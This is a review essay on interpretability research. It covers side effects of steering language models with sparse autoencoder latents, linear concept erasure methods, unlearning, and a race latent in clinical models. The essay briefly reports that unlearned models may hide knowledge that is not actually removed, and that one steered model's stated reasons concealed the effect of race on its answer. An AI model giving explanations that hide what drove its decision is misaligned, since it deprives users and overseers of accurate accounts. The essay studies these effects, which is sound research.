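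Side effects also depended on which of two behaviours was steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict these cases. Even the best of several similarity measures explained only 23% of the variation in side effects.

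Bundling in the examples could produce this kind of asymmetry. Thorough answers tend to include caveats, so a direction built from them may also encode some uncertainty. A direction built from answers that admit uncertainty may also encode some brevity, if those answers are often brief. Rebuilding both directions from answers of matched length would test this explanation.

### Predicting side effects before steering

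Cosine similarity does not account for how later layers transform the steering direction. Ong and colleagues therefore used ordinary, unsteered text to learn a map from changes at one layer to changes at a later one. They applied this map to each steering direction and measured the result with a probe for each behaviour. The method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease for 68–78% of the large side effects it flagged.

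Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which latents would steer cleanly, using only statistics collected beforehand. Examples are how close a latent's direction lies to those of other latents, and how widely it affects the scores of possible next words. Duan steered 300 latents in each of four models and measured two things:

- Stability is how consistently a latent changes the next-word scores in different contexts. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between the change in each context and the mean change.
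- Collateral is the number of later latents whose activity changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the next-word scores.

The statistics predicted the number of disturbed latents with rank correlations of 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. The best single predictor differed between models. Duan then took a new set of latents, picked those predicted to disturb the fewest and the most other latents, and steered with both groups on new text.

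| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61, 0.54 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17, 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43, 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22, 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21, 0.28 |

Choosing latents this way reduced collateral changes by about a quarter in Llama but by only 4% in Gemma. Each group contained just 25 to 32 latents.

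The measure of collateral is also limited as evidence of bundling because it counts every disturbed latent equally. A "Russian" latent that disturbs latents for Moscow and the Kremlin gets the same score as one that disturbs latents for cakes and tax law. The first disturbance could come from bundling or from the latent's normal effect, but the second probably has another cause. Scoring related and unrelated latents separately would make the measure more informative.

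In an earlier paper, *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) tried to reduce side effects rather than predict them. They used sparse autoencoder latents to measure what a steering vector changes, then designed vectors to affect one chosen latent while disturbing the others as little as possible. These vectors balanced steering and coherent text better than two standard methods did.

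### When a latent has no single effect

An average side effect can be small because the latent has little effect on the other concept, or because it has large effects that differ between contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of possible next words across contexts. If the latent simply turned one concept up or down, the changes would all point in the same direction.

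Of 10,632 latents that help determine which country a city is in, drawn from three types of SAE, only 25 had effects along a single direction. About a fifth had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. The rest had no clear pattern. Of 239 latents selected for being active in tasks such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule, three had effects along a single direction.

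Some of this variation would appear even with a pure latent. When a "France" latent is removed, the model's output shifts to an alternative, which may be Japan in one prompt and Spain in another. Adding a latent avoids that problem, but the stability scores of about 0.2 in Duan's two larger models suggest that its effects can still vary a great deal. A researcher who tests the "Russian" latent on one kind of prompt therefore can't assume it will have the same side effects on another.

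When a direction is built from labelled examples, those examples can give some warning that steering will be unreliable. One sign is scatter in the differences between positive and negative examples, which Braun found for hard-to-steer behaviours. Another is poor separation of the positive and negative texts along the difference in means. Both checks require only the training activations, but neither shows which unwanted cues a direction contains. If every Russian text in a dataset mentions vodka, the differences can agree perfectly even though the direction combines Russian with vodka.

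Braun also built steering vectors for the same behaviours using seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly well, so successful steering doesn't show that a vector is the direction the model itself uses to represent a concept. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* reached a similar conclusion by breaking down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE latents. The latent for the matching concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, though missing or mislabelled latents could account for some of the failed matches.

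### Steering the output language

Language is an easier steering target than most concepts because software can check which language a model is writing in. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose latents much as Deng and colleagues had, using 1,000 sentences translated into six languages.

They then asked models to translate English sentences without naming the target language, and steered them towards German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. For comparison, they either named the language in the prompt or steered with language neurons. The table gives averages over the five languages. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

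| Model | Prompt: correct language, BLEU | SAE latent: correct language, BLEU | Neurons: correct language, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98%, 31 | 96%, 9 | 5%, 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97%, 35 | 91%, 12 | 25%, 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95%, 31 | 91%, 15 | 45%, 11 |

Steering with latents changed the output language almost as reliably as a prompt did, but the BLEU scores were less than half as high. The translations themselves were mostly correct, but the steered models kept writing afterwards, and one French translation ended in a long string of "2.2.2.2". The models also made smaller errors, such as starting a German sentence with "Auf Montag" instead of "Am Montag". Raising the steering strength by half did not lower the BLEU scores, so excessive strength is not the obvious explanation. Zwirner and colleagues also reported results for the best latent for each language on this task, which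 probably makes the method look better than it is.

Steering did better on a harder task, in which Llama had to read a passage and question in English and answer in another language.

| Answers in the requested language | German | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 29% | 20% |
| SAE latent | 38% | 80% | 82% |
| Both | 84% | 95% | 96% |

Among answers in the requested language, 55–71% were correct with steering and 62–75% with prompting. Combining steering and prompting gave the most correct answers overall in all three languages.

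Text can get much worse even when the target score is high. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Tool for Steering the Output Language* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues) reported that 77% of outputs were classified as Spanish in an earlier experiment on Gemma 2 2B, but the BLEU score was only 0.6. One sample contained invented words such as "elpoliciembre", which mean nothing but look Spanish to a language classifier.

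Neither study measured whether the content became more German or more Chinese too. A simple test would be to ask for breakfast recipes in English, steer the answers into Japanese, and compare them with English answers translated into Japanese. If the steered model suggests miso soup more often, steering has a cultural side effect. Asking for Japanese in the prompt, without steering, would then show whether the effect comes from the latent or occurs whenever the model writes in Japanese.

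### Steering towards a country

The main worry about steering a model toward a culture is that it will become more stereotyped rather than better informed. Veselovsky and colleagues compared steering to stating in the prompt where the user lived. They built the steering vector from the difference between activations with and without a statement such as "I live in Turkey". In Gemma 2 9B, 61% of answers to questions about names were local with the local language alone, 74% with steering and 91% with the statement. For questions about cities, the shares were 43%, 80% and 100%.

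When the model wrote 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, the versions were more alike if the prompt named the country. For Russian, their average similarity rose from 0.265 to 0.312 with the country named, but only to 0.283 with steering. A judge model also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than the stories from prompts that named the country.

However, the two methods were not matched in strength. Steering moved the answers only part of the way towards the local culture, so we would expect it to produce fewer stereotypes even if it were no more precise. A fairer comparison would weaken the prompt, perhaps to "I once lived in Turkey", until both methods produced the same share of local answers.

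Khanuja and colleagues steered towards 22 countries with combinations of latents. Judges compared steered text from their best setup on Gemma 2 9B with text from a prompt naming the country. They preferred the steered text for cultural faithfulness in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text in 24%. For the use of less common cultural details, they preferred the steered text in 53% and the prompted text in 17%. But the researchers had picked, for each country, the lowest strength at which steering scored higher than the prompt on a cultural rating, which favours steering in this comparison. Rare details also aren't necessarily less stereotyped, since an obscure folk costume can be as much of a caricature as a famous one.

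The results varied between countries. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 faithfulness comparisons. Steering towards Egypt won 5 and lost 11, but won 13 and lost 5 when the prompt also named the country. Steering towards Japan made the text more similar to the model's typical patterns for South Korea and China, as we would expect if the direction includes latents that these countries share.

Steering seems better at changing a model's tendencies than at supplying the facts that go with them. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) used steering to help models answer questions about everyday life in different cultures, but average gains were below half a percentage point. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar contrast outside culture. Steering slightly outperformed prompting for personality traits (90.8 vs. 87.9) but did far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 vs. 89.1).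 Steering can also damage what the model already does well. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial performance losses even when steering with latents controlled the intended behaviour.

### One direction, four tasks

So far we have assumed that a stronger push along a direction gives more of the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that this can fail completely. Hewitt trained a single direction v and four strengths so that

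h + α₁v, h + α₂v, h + α₃v and h + α₄v

each steered a model towards a different task, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but adding them together steered towards an unrelated third one.

Steering too strongly usually produces broken text, which a check of text quality will catch. But Hewitt's direction can produce a different behaviour at a different strength, so a model could pass that check and still behave wrongly. Combining two vectors that are safe separately may also be unsafe.

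However, Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so the result may show what is possible rather than what is typical. With thousands of dimensions and a nonlinear network, an optimiser may be able to find a direction with almost any set of effects, much as it can find an image that a classifier mistakes for something else. Ong and colleagues used ordinary differences in means and found nearly straight lines, which supports this objection, at least within the range of strengths they tested.

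Hewitt rejects the objection that differences in means or SAE latents are more natural than trained vectors, because an average of activations is also an odd object and trained vectors tend to steer better. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

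The reply seems right about frequency, because an experiment that searches for an unusual vector doesn't measure how many ordinary ones behave that way. But it doesn't justify testing a direction at one strength and assuming its effects at others. Researchers could estimate how common the problem is by taking directions they built for other purposes, steering at the full range of strengths that keep the text coherent, and scoring behaviours unrelated to the target.

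## What is lost and what survives when a concept is removed

When a direction bundles a concept with correlated cues, removing the concept also removes those cues, just as steering towards it affects them. Removal can also leave part of the concept behind, and a single erasure can have both problems. Suppose an employer wants to delete candidates' nationality from the activations of a model that sorts job applications. Over-removal might also delete the fact that a candidate speaks Russian, which may matter for the job. Under-removal would leave enough information about nationality for the model to keep using it.

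### Removing one direction

The earlier example with invented numbers shows how this happens. The activation was h = L·u + C·v + noise, where L marks Russian texts and C marks mentions of vodka. Vodka appears in 80% of the Russian texts and 10% of the others, so the difference in means was u + 0.7v. To remove it, we divide it by its length, 1.22, to get a direction d, and subtract the part of the activation that lies along d:

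h′ = h − (d · h) d

This leaves one axis of the plane that contained u and v. Apart from noise, a text's position on that axis is (C − 0.7L) / 1.22.

| Text | Position after removal |
|---|---|
| Russian, with vodka | 0.25 |
| Russian, without vodka | −0.57 |
| Not Russian, with vodka | 0.82 |
| Not Russian, without vodka | 0 |

The Russian texts and the others now both average 0.08. But among texts that mention vodka, the Russian ones are 0.57 below the rest, and the gap is the same among texts that don't mention it. Anyone who knows whether a text mentions vodka can therefore still work out its language from its value, and with a noise variance of 0.01 they would be right 99.8% of the time. The difference that a mention of vodka makes has also shrunk from 1 to 0.82.

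Both errors come from the correlation. If the vodka rates of the two groups differ by g, the surviving language gap is g/√(1 + g²) and the surviving vodka gap is 1/√(1 + g²). With balanced data, g is zero, so the removal erases the language signal completely and leaves the vodka signal unchanged.

### Repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced a more thorough method in *Null It Out* (2020). It has three steps:

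1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced a method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, then removes the direction the classifier uses. The paper tested the method on GloVe, a set of word vectors, by removing the difference between words associated with men and words associated with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered the distinction with 85% accuracy.

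In the vodka example, repeating the removal also deletes the vodka signal. With a noise variance of 0.01, a good first probe gives vodka only 0.05 times as much weight as language, so the first round removes almost only the language signal. On the remaining axis, however, Russian texts average 0.75 and the others 0.10, because more Russian texts mention vodka. The second probe uses this difference, so the second round removes it.

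Ravfogel and colleagues saw losses of this kind when they removed race from a classifier that judged whether tweets were happy or sad. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English and gave the sad tweets the opposite mix.

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
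| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Some of the loss in the last two rows is harmless, because the original classifier was using race as a cue for sentiment. But the final accuracy is well below the 76% that the classifier reached when race was not a useful cue, which suggests that the method also removed information about sentiment.

A single projection along the difference in means avoids some of this damage. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that it hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection did, and changed the similarities between other words less. Repeated projection scored better on one test of biased word associations.

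### Why the probe is a poor guide

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for a language can give weight to a correlated cue such as vodka even when direct evidence of the language identifies every example correctly. The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If a cue agrees with the concept in those few examples, giving it some weight increases the margin.

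Removing the tilted direction mixes the two concepts. In one illustration, the model represents profession and gender separately, and a fair classifier uses only profession. After one projection removes the tilted direction, two people with the same profession but different genders fall on opposite sides of the classifier's boundary.

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples with the same value of the unwanted concept, so that the classifiers didn't use it. Removing the concept should then have changed nothing. But when they used repeated projection to remove the concept of negation words from a classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, its accuracy fell to chance in every setting they tried where negation and contradiction were correlated. It stayed above chance only when they were uncorrelated.

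Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, a classifier had to detect number words while ignoring sentence length. The classifier didn't depend on length at first, but trying to remove length made it do so. At one level of correlation, by the time accuracy began to fall, changing the length altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

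These results also weaken the common argument in interpretability research that a model must have been using a concept if removing that concept lowers the model's performance. The drop could come from the loss of a correlated cue.

### What least-squares erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition under which linear classifiers can't predict a concept from a model's activations, and derives the smallest change to the activations that meets it. The condition is that every group of texts has the same average activation, where a group is all the texts that share a value of the concept. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. For a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, its average loss on the real texts is therefore at least as high as it would be if each text's activation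 were replaced by its group's average. If those averages are identical, the classifier can't do better than giving every text the same score.

LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this works out as

h′ = h − δ · [w · (h − μ)] / (w · δ)

Here δ is the difference in means, μ is the average activation and w is Fisher's discriminant. LEACE uses the filter to estimate how Russian a text is, then subtracts the pattern. In the vodka example with a noise variance of 0.01, it moves the four kinds of text to 0.29, −0.68, 0.97 and 0. These are the positions from the simple projection, stretched by 18%. The vodka signal keeps 97% of its strength instead of 82%, but the language can still be read from the activations among texts with the same cue.

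The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only the texts used to fit the erasure. On new texts, the group averages will differ slightly.
- It doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. In the example, Russian and other texts alternate along the axis, so a small neural network could use several cut-offs and identify the language of about 91% of texts.
- It doesn't cover every rule based on a linear score. After the simple projection, calling a text Russian whenever its position is above 0.12 would be right 76% of the time. Logistic regression wouldn't find this rule, because it would be confidently wrong about the English texts that mention vodka.
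- It covers the population as a whole and not the groups within it. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender might be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses.

The last limit probably explains why bias came back in one experiment. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and used a classifier on the edited activations to predict people's professions from short biographies. They measured bias as the typical gap between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier got right.

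| | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, with a refitted classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier restored most of the gap. Gender was still linearly unpredictable across the whole dataset, but the refitted classifier could use gender differences within each profession. In a similar test, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe on people from a single profession. The gap stayed at 0.095 even when they refitted the classifier, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and they used 300 probes instead of one small edit.

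Because LEACE makes a small edit, researchers can apply it at every layer of a language model. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun. The prediction error of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. An older method that ignores correlations within the activations raised the error to 3.24, so using that method alone would have greatly overstated the importance of parts of speech. The LEACE figure may also be too high, since it includes the effect of losing anything else that correlates with parts of speech.

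### Two kinds of erasure that conflict

An obvious improvement would be to make the Russian and English averages equal within each cue group as well as overall. When the concept and the cue are correlated, this is impossible without losing the cue. Suppose the averages depend only on whether a text mentions vodka, with m₁ for texts that do and m₀ for texts that don't. The overall difference between Russian and other texts is then

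(0.8 m₁ + 0.2 m₀) − (0.1 m₁ + 0.9 m₀) = 0.7 (m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if m₁ = m₀, which means no linear signal of vodka remains. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They propose a variant of LEACE that does not require overall equality and removes only the differences within each group. In the vodka example, it would remove u and leave v unchanged. The language would then be readable only to the extent that it can be inferred from vodka.

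Both methods were tested on chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. Each score is the chance of ranking a random image with the condition or tube above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | No erasure | LEACE | Within-group variant |
|---|---|---|---|
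| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Chest tube, all images | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Chest tube, images with the same diagnosis | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

After LEACE, the erased activations still revealed a great deal about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis (last row). An auditor could miss this because the diagnosis alone predicted the tube better (0.89) than the erased activations did (0.80). LEACE also reduced accuracy on the task much more than the variant did, without hiding the tube any better among patients with the same diagnosis.

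Neither method stopped leakage to a neural network, which accounted for most of what remained. The variant's advantage also depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly correlated, this advantage was too small to pass the test He and colleagues had set in advance. The experiments used image models, but the proof applies to any activations.

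In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE, which equalises the overall averages like LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label. They prove that preserving this covariance makes no difference if someone then refits a linear classifier without regularisation, because SPLICE and LEACE delete the same direction. It does matter in a language model whose later layers stay fixed.

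The experiment tested whether Llama models predicted "he" or "she" after sentences about people in various jobs. Some job titles, such as "plumber", are male only by stereotype, while others, such as "waiter" (versus "waitress"), are male by definition. The aim was to remove the effect of the stereotype while keeping the effect of the definition. The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he", so 1 means no effect.

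| Model | Stereotype: original, LEACE, SPLICE | Fact: original, LEACE, SPLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.6, 0.9, 0.8 | 15.7, 12.1, 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 20.2, 16.3, 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 19.0, 7.7, 13.4 |

Both methods removed the stereotype, and SPLICE kept more of the factual information. In the Llama 2 models, it made the effect of the facts larger than before the removal. The vodka example suggests this happens because SPLICE has to stretch what remains in order to delete u + 0.7v and still keep the average difference between texts with and without vodka. A mention of vodka then moves the activation by 2.4 instead of 1, and the language gap among texts with the same cue grows from 1 to 1.7. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort activations and sometimes fails in the middle layers of a model.

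They also tried removing the concept of language from a classifier of toxic comments in English, German and French. The more strongly toxicity correlated with one language in the training data, the more SPLICE improved on LEACE.

### Letting people choose what to ablate

All of these methods need data in which the concept does not perfectly predict the task label. If every doctor in the data is a man and every nurse is a woman, the gender and profession labels divide the examples identically, so erasing one erases the other.

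SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), uses human judgement to get around this. The researcher trains a profession classifier on the biographies in which gender and profession are perfectly correlated, then finds the SAE latents that affect its answers. A person examines what each latent responds to and ablates those that seem irrelevant to profession, such as latents for feminine pronouns. Marks and colleagues found that the ablations made the classifier better at identifying professions when gender no longer predicted them.

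This can succeed where LEACE can't because the model and the SAE learned from much more text than the biographies. Gender and profession don't always go together in that text, so the SAE may have separate latents for them. If it has a single latent for nursing and feminine pronouns, keeping that latent leaves in some gender information, but ablating it removes some information about profession. Absorption causes a different problem, because more specific latents may carry gender information without appearing to.

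*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes the spurious-correlation benchmark mentioned earlier, which is based on this idea. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the quantities behind its score, which amount to

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

The best possible accuracy comes from a probe trained directly on the wanted concept. For example, if ablation raises accuracy from 60% to 81% and the best possible is 95%, the score is 0.6. The usual version ablates 10 latents. When the score is low, the ablation may have left in gender information or removed some profession information, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two.

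A second benchmark in the collection measures over-removal more directly. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes it, researchers train probes for four classes of the same kind, ablate the latents that matter most for one class, and compare that probe's drop in accuracy with the average drop for the other three. If the classes were languages, a "Russian" ablation that also damaged the Ukrainian probe would score badly. But the comparison classes don't include cues such as vodka, so the benchmark would not detect their loss.

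### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge, such as a set of dangerous facts, rather than a label such as gender. Researchers judge it by both how much of the target knowledge the model has lost and how much of its other ability it has kept.

One direct way to try this is to suppress the SAE latents that respond to the target subject. In an early test listed by MATS, a research training programme, setting latents to zero was ineffective, and only pushing them to negative values worked. Suppressing several latents at once could remove several topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The test doesn't establish why zero was not enough. Other latents may carry the same information, as in absorption. A negative value also steers the model away from the subject, in addition to removing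 the latent's contribution.

The benchmark version combines forgetting and retained ability in one score. In the tests that *AbsTopK* reports, the researchers set the selected latents to negative values whenever they became active. They then took the lowest accuracy on questions about hazardous biology among the settings that kept general knowledge above 99%, presumably of its original level. This prevents an SAE from scoring well by damaging the model's general ability. But a broad knowledge test contains few questions close to the target, so a model could still pass after losing much of its ordinary biology, which is where bundling would do most of its damage.

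A wrong answer after unlearning can also mean that the model still has the knowledge but no longer produces it. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of public models trained to forget hazardous knowledge and compared each model with its original. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Their companion study suggests that removal is difficult partly because researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represent related concepts. Deleting them would therefore damage related knowledge, but the fact can still be recovered if they remain.

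*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical account of hiding that divides a model into a backbone, which builds internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Training can make the decoder almost completely stop using a concept that the backbone still represents. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concludes that no existing method reliably matches retraining a model without the unwanted data. For this reason, *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that teaching a model to refuse certain questions shouldn't count as unlearning.

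Some evidence suggests that removal does more than hide knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to read from a model's activations whether it knows an answer that it isn't giving. After RMU and another fine-tuning method, this reading fell to the level for facts the model had never known. But the paper defines knowledge as erased if no prompt brings it back, and acknowledges that a little further training can restore some of it. This result and the evidence for hiding could both be right if the weights keep traces of the facts even when those traces don't show up in the activations. The findings may also differ because the studies used different models and tools.

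*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes a method, designed to pass a stricter test, that trains the model to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about a person. Afterwards, the model refused more than 90% of questions about the person, and its answers to probing questions were about as uncertain as random guesses.

A model can also infer a deleted fact from other facts it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses the term "deep unlearning" only for cases where the remaining knowledge no longer implies the deleted fact. For example, deleting the fact that someone is Russian doesn't qualify if the model retains the facts that they were born in Moscow and represented Russia at the Olympics. Deleting those facts as well would be reasonable if the aim is to hide the person's nationality, but would remove too much if the aim is to correct one false statement.

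What replaces a deleted answer also matters. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that methods that only suppress knowledge can cause models to produce gibberish or harmful false answers. When asked about an incident in Britney Spears's life, one model altered this way brought up Michael Jackson's death.

### Test sets that hold the cue fixed

To measure over-removal and under-removal separately, researchers need texts in which the concept and the cue vary independently. If the concept is the Russian language and the cue is vodka, they could write short passages about a dinner, each in four versions that combine Russian or English with vodka or gin. After erasing the concept, they would train new probes on some passages and test them on others.

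| Probe | Texts | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian or English | All mention vodka, then all mention gin | Chance |
| Vodka or gin | All in Russian, then all in English | As accurate as before the erasure |

A result above chance in the first row means that too little was removed, and a fall in the second row means that too much was. The simple projection along u + 0.7v would fail both tests. The first test needs a neural network as well as a linear probe, because information that a linear probe can't detect often survives. It would also help to repeat the second test with cues that weren't used to fit the erasure, such as Moscow addresses.

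In a test for nationality, every message would be in English and state where the writer is from. A Russian and a Norwegian would each write one message about vodka and one about gin, living in Moscow in half the messages and in Oslo in the rest. Besides training probes, the researcher would ask the model where the writer is from and how the writer can apply for a passport. To check for over-removal, the researcher would ask about Russia itself, such as what its capital is or who its best-known novelists are. A model that can no longer use a writer's nationality should still be able to answer these questions.

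Similar questions would clarify what ablating the culture neurons removed. The same design works for ablating a race latent in a hiring or medical model, where the information to keep is the candidate's qualifications or the patient's symptoms.

Within-group erasure needs enough examples of the rare combinations. In the X-ray study by He and colleagues, few patients had a chest tube without a collapsed lung, so there were only about 100 such images for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions, and the erasure was least effective in that group. The equivalent in the dinner passages would be a shortage of Russian texts about gin.

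Two controls would show whether the erasure caused a change. One is to remove random directions, as Belrose and colleagues did. The other, which Kumar and colleagues recommend, is to apply the erasure to a classifier that never used the concept and check that it still doesn't. For unlearning, the researcher could also retrain the model briefly on a few of the deleted facts. If the other deleted facts return too, the model had not lost them.

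An erasure that passes both rows of the table will still fail an ordinary audit of uncontrolled text, because vodka remains a clue to the language. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the erasure. For an employer who wants a model to treat equally qualified candidates alike, equality within each qualification group is enough. Someone who publishes activations and wants to hide the writers' nationality has to remove the clues as well, and lose whatever else they were useful for.

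## Race detectors in medical, lending, admissions and hiring decisions

A bundled detector can act as a proxy inside a model, letting a decision depend on race even when the text doesn't state it. If a "Black patient" detector also responds to cocaine use, a note about cocaine can lead the model to treat the patient as Black. If the detector also passes ideas of crime and violence to later layers, a note that merely says a patient is Black can lead the model to treat the patient as dangerous. Deleting race from the note would prevent only the second problem.

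Researchers looked for such detectors before large language models existed. In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. They removed it from words that should be gender-neutral, such as job titles. Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that words with similar gender stereotypes still clustered together afterwards.

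### A clinical latent for Black patients

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for race latents in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They used hospital discharge summaries for patients who described themselves as Black or white. For each summary, they recorded the highest activation of each of about 16,000 latents in a middle layer, then trained a probe to predict race from those values.

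In both models, the most predictive latent was one for African-American ethnicity. By itself, it ranked a random Black patient above a random white patient 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one (AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5).

Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the latent probably uses other cues too. If it responded only to statements that a patient is Black, its AUROC would be 0.5 + q/2, where q is the share of Black patients' summaries that contain such a statement. If q were 4.3%, the AUROC would be 0.52. An AUROC of 0.72 would require q to be 44%, which is consistent with 4.3% of all summaries mentioning race only if fewer than one in ten patients were Black.

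The other cues appear in the texts that activated the latent most strongly. Some mentioned conditions that are relatively common among Black patients, such as preterm labor and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). Others mentioned cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration or an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and one of the texts that activated it most strongly was about a patient whose son was in prison.

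The SAEs had learned these latents without racial labels, so the probe's training examples didn't create the mixture. Those examples did affect which latent ranked highest, because the probe favors any latent that distinguishes Black from white patients at this one Boston hospital.

The examples strongly suggest bundling but don't quite establish it, because a summary that mentions cocaine may contain other signs of race. A direct test would compare the latent's activity on two versions of a note that says the patient is white, one that mentions a history of cocaine use and one that doesn't.

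### Steering towards "belligerent"

To find out whether the latent affects decisions, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They steered by raising the latent's activity:

new activity = old activity + α × (highest activity of any latent)

They did the same with latents for white people. The table shows how much the share of "Yes" answers changed and how often the model gave the patient the intended race.

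| Model | Latent | Change in "Yes" answers | Intended race stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | +51 points | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | −1 point | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | +80 points | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +9 points | 100% |

The choice of α contributed to these very large effects. The researchers chose it on another 100 accounts using the share of "Yes" answers divided by the text's perplexity, which favors strengths that produce many "Yes" answers. The comparison with white latents is also uneven because the researchers took those latents from later layers, after finding that every candidate in the middle layers also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell".

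The prompt is a bigger problem because it required every answer to begin with "Race:" and the patient's race. The steered model typically wrote "African American" before judging the risk, so the latent may have affected the judgment only through those words.

Two more experiments could separate these possibilities. The first would begin the model's answer with "Race: African American" without steering it. If "Yes" answers rise as much as they did with steering, the written label is enough to explain the effect. The second would steer the model without asking for the race. If "Yes" answers still rise, the latent also affects the judgment in a way that doesn't depend on the written label.

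Even then, we wouldn't know whether the model links Black patients with violence or whether the latent's direction itself partly encodes violence. Adding a patient's race to the original account would be closer to ordinary use, because it wouldn't force the latent to a chosen value.

The models' explanations never gave race as a reason. In one example, the steered model's explanation listed stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor who read only the explanation could not tell that race had affected the answer.

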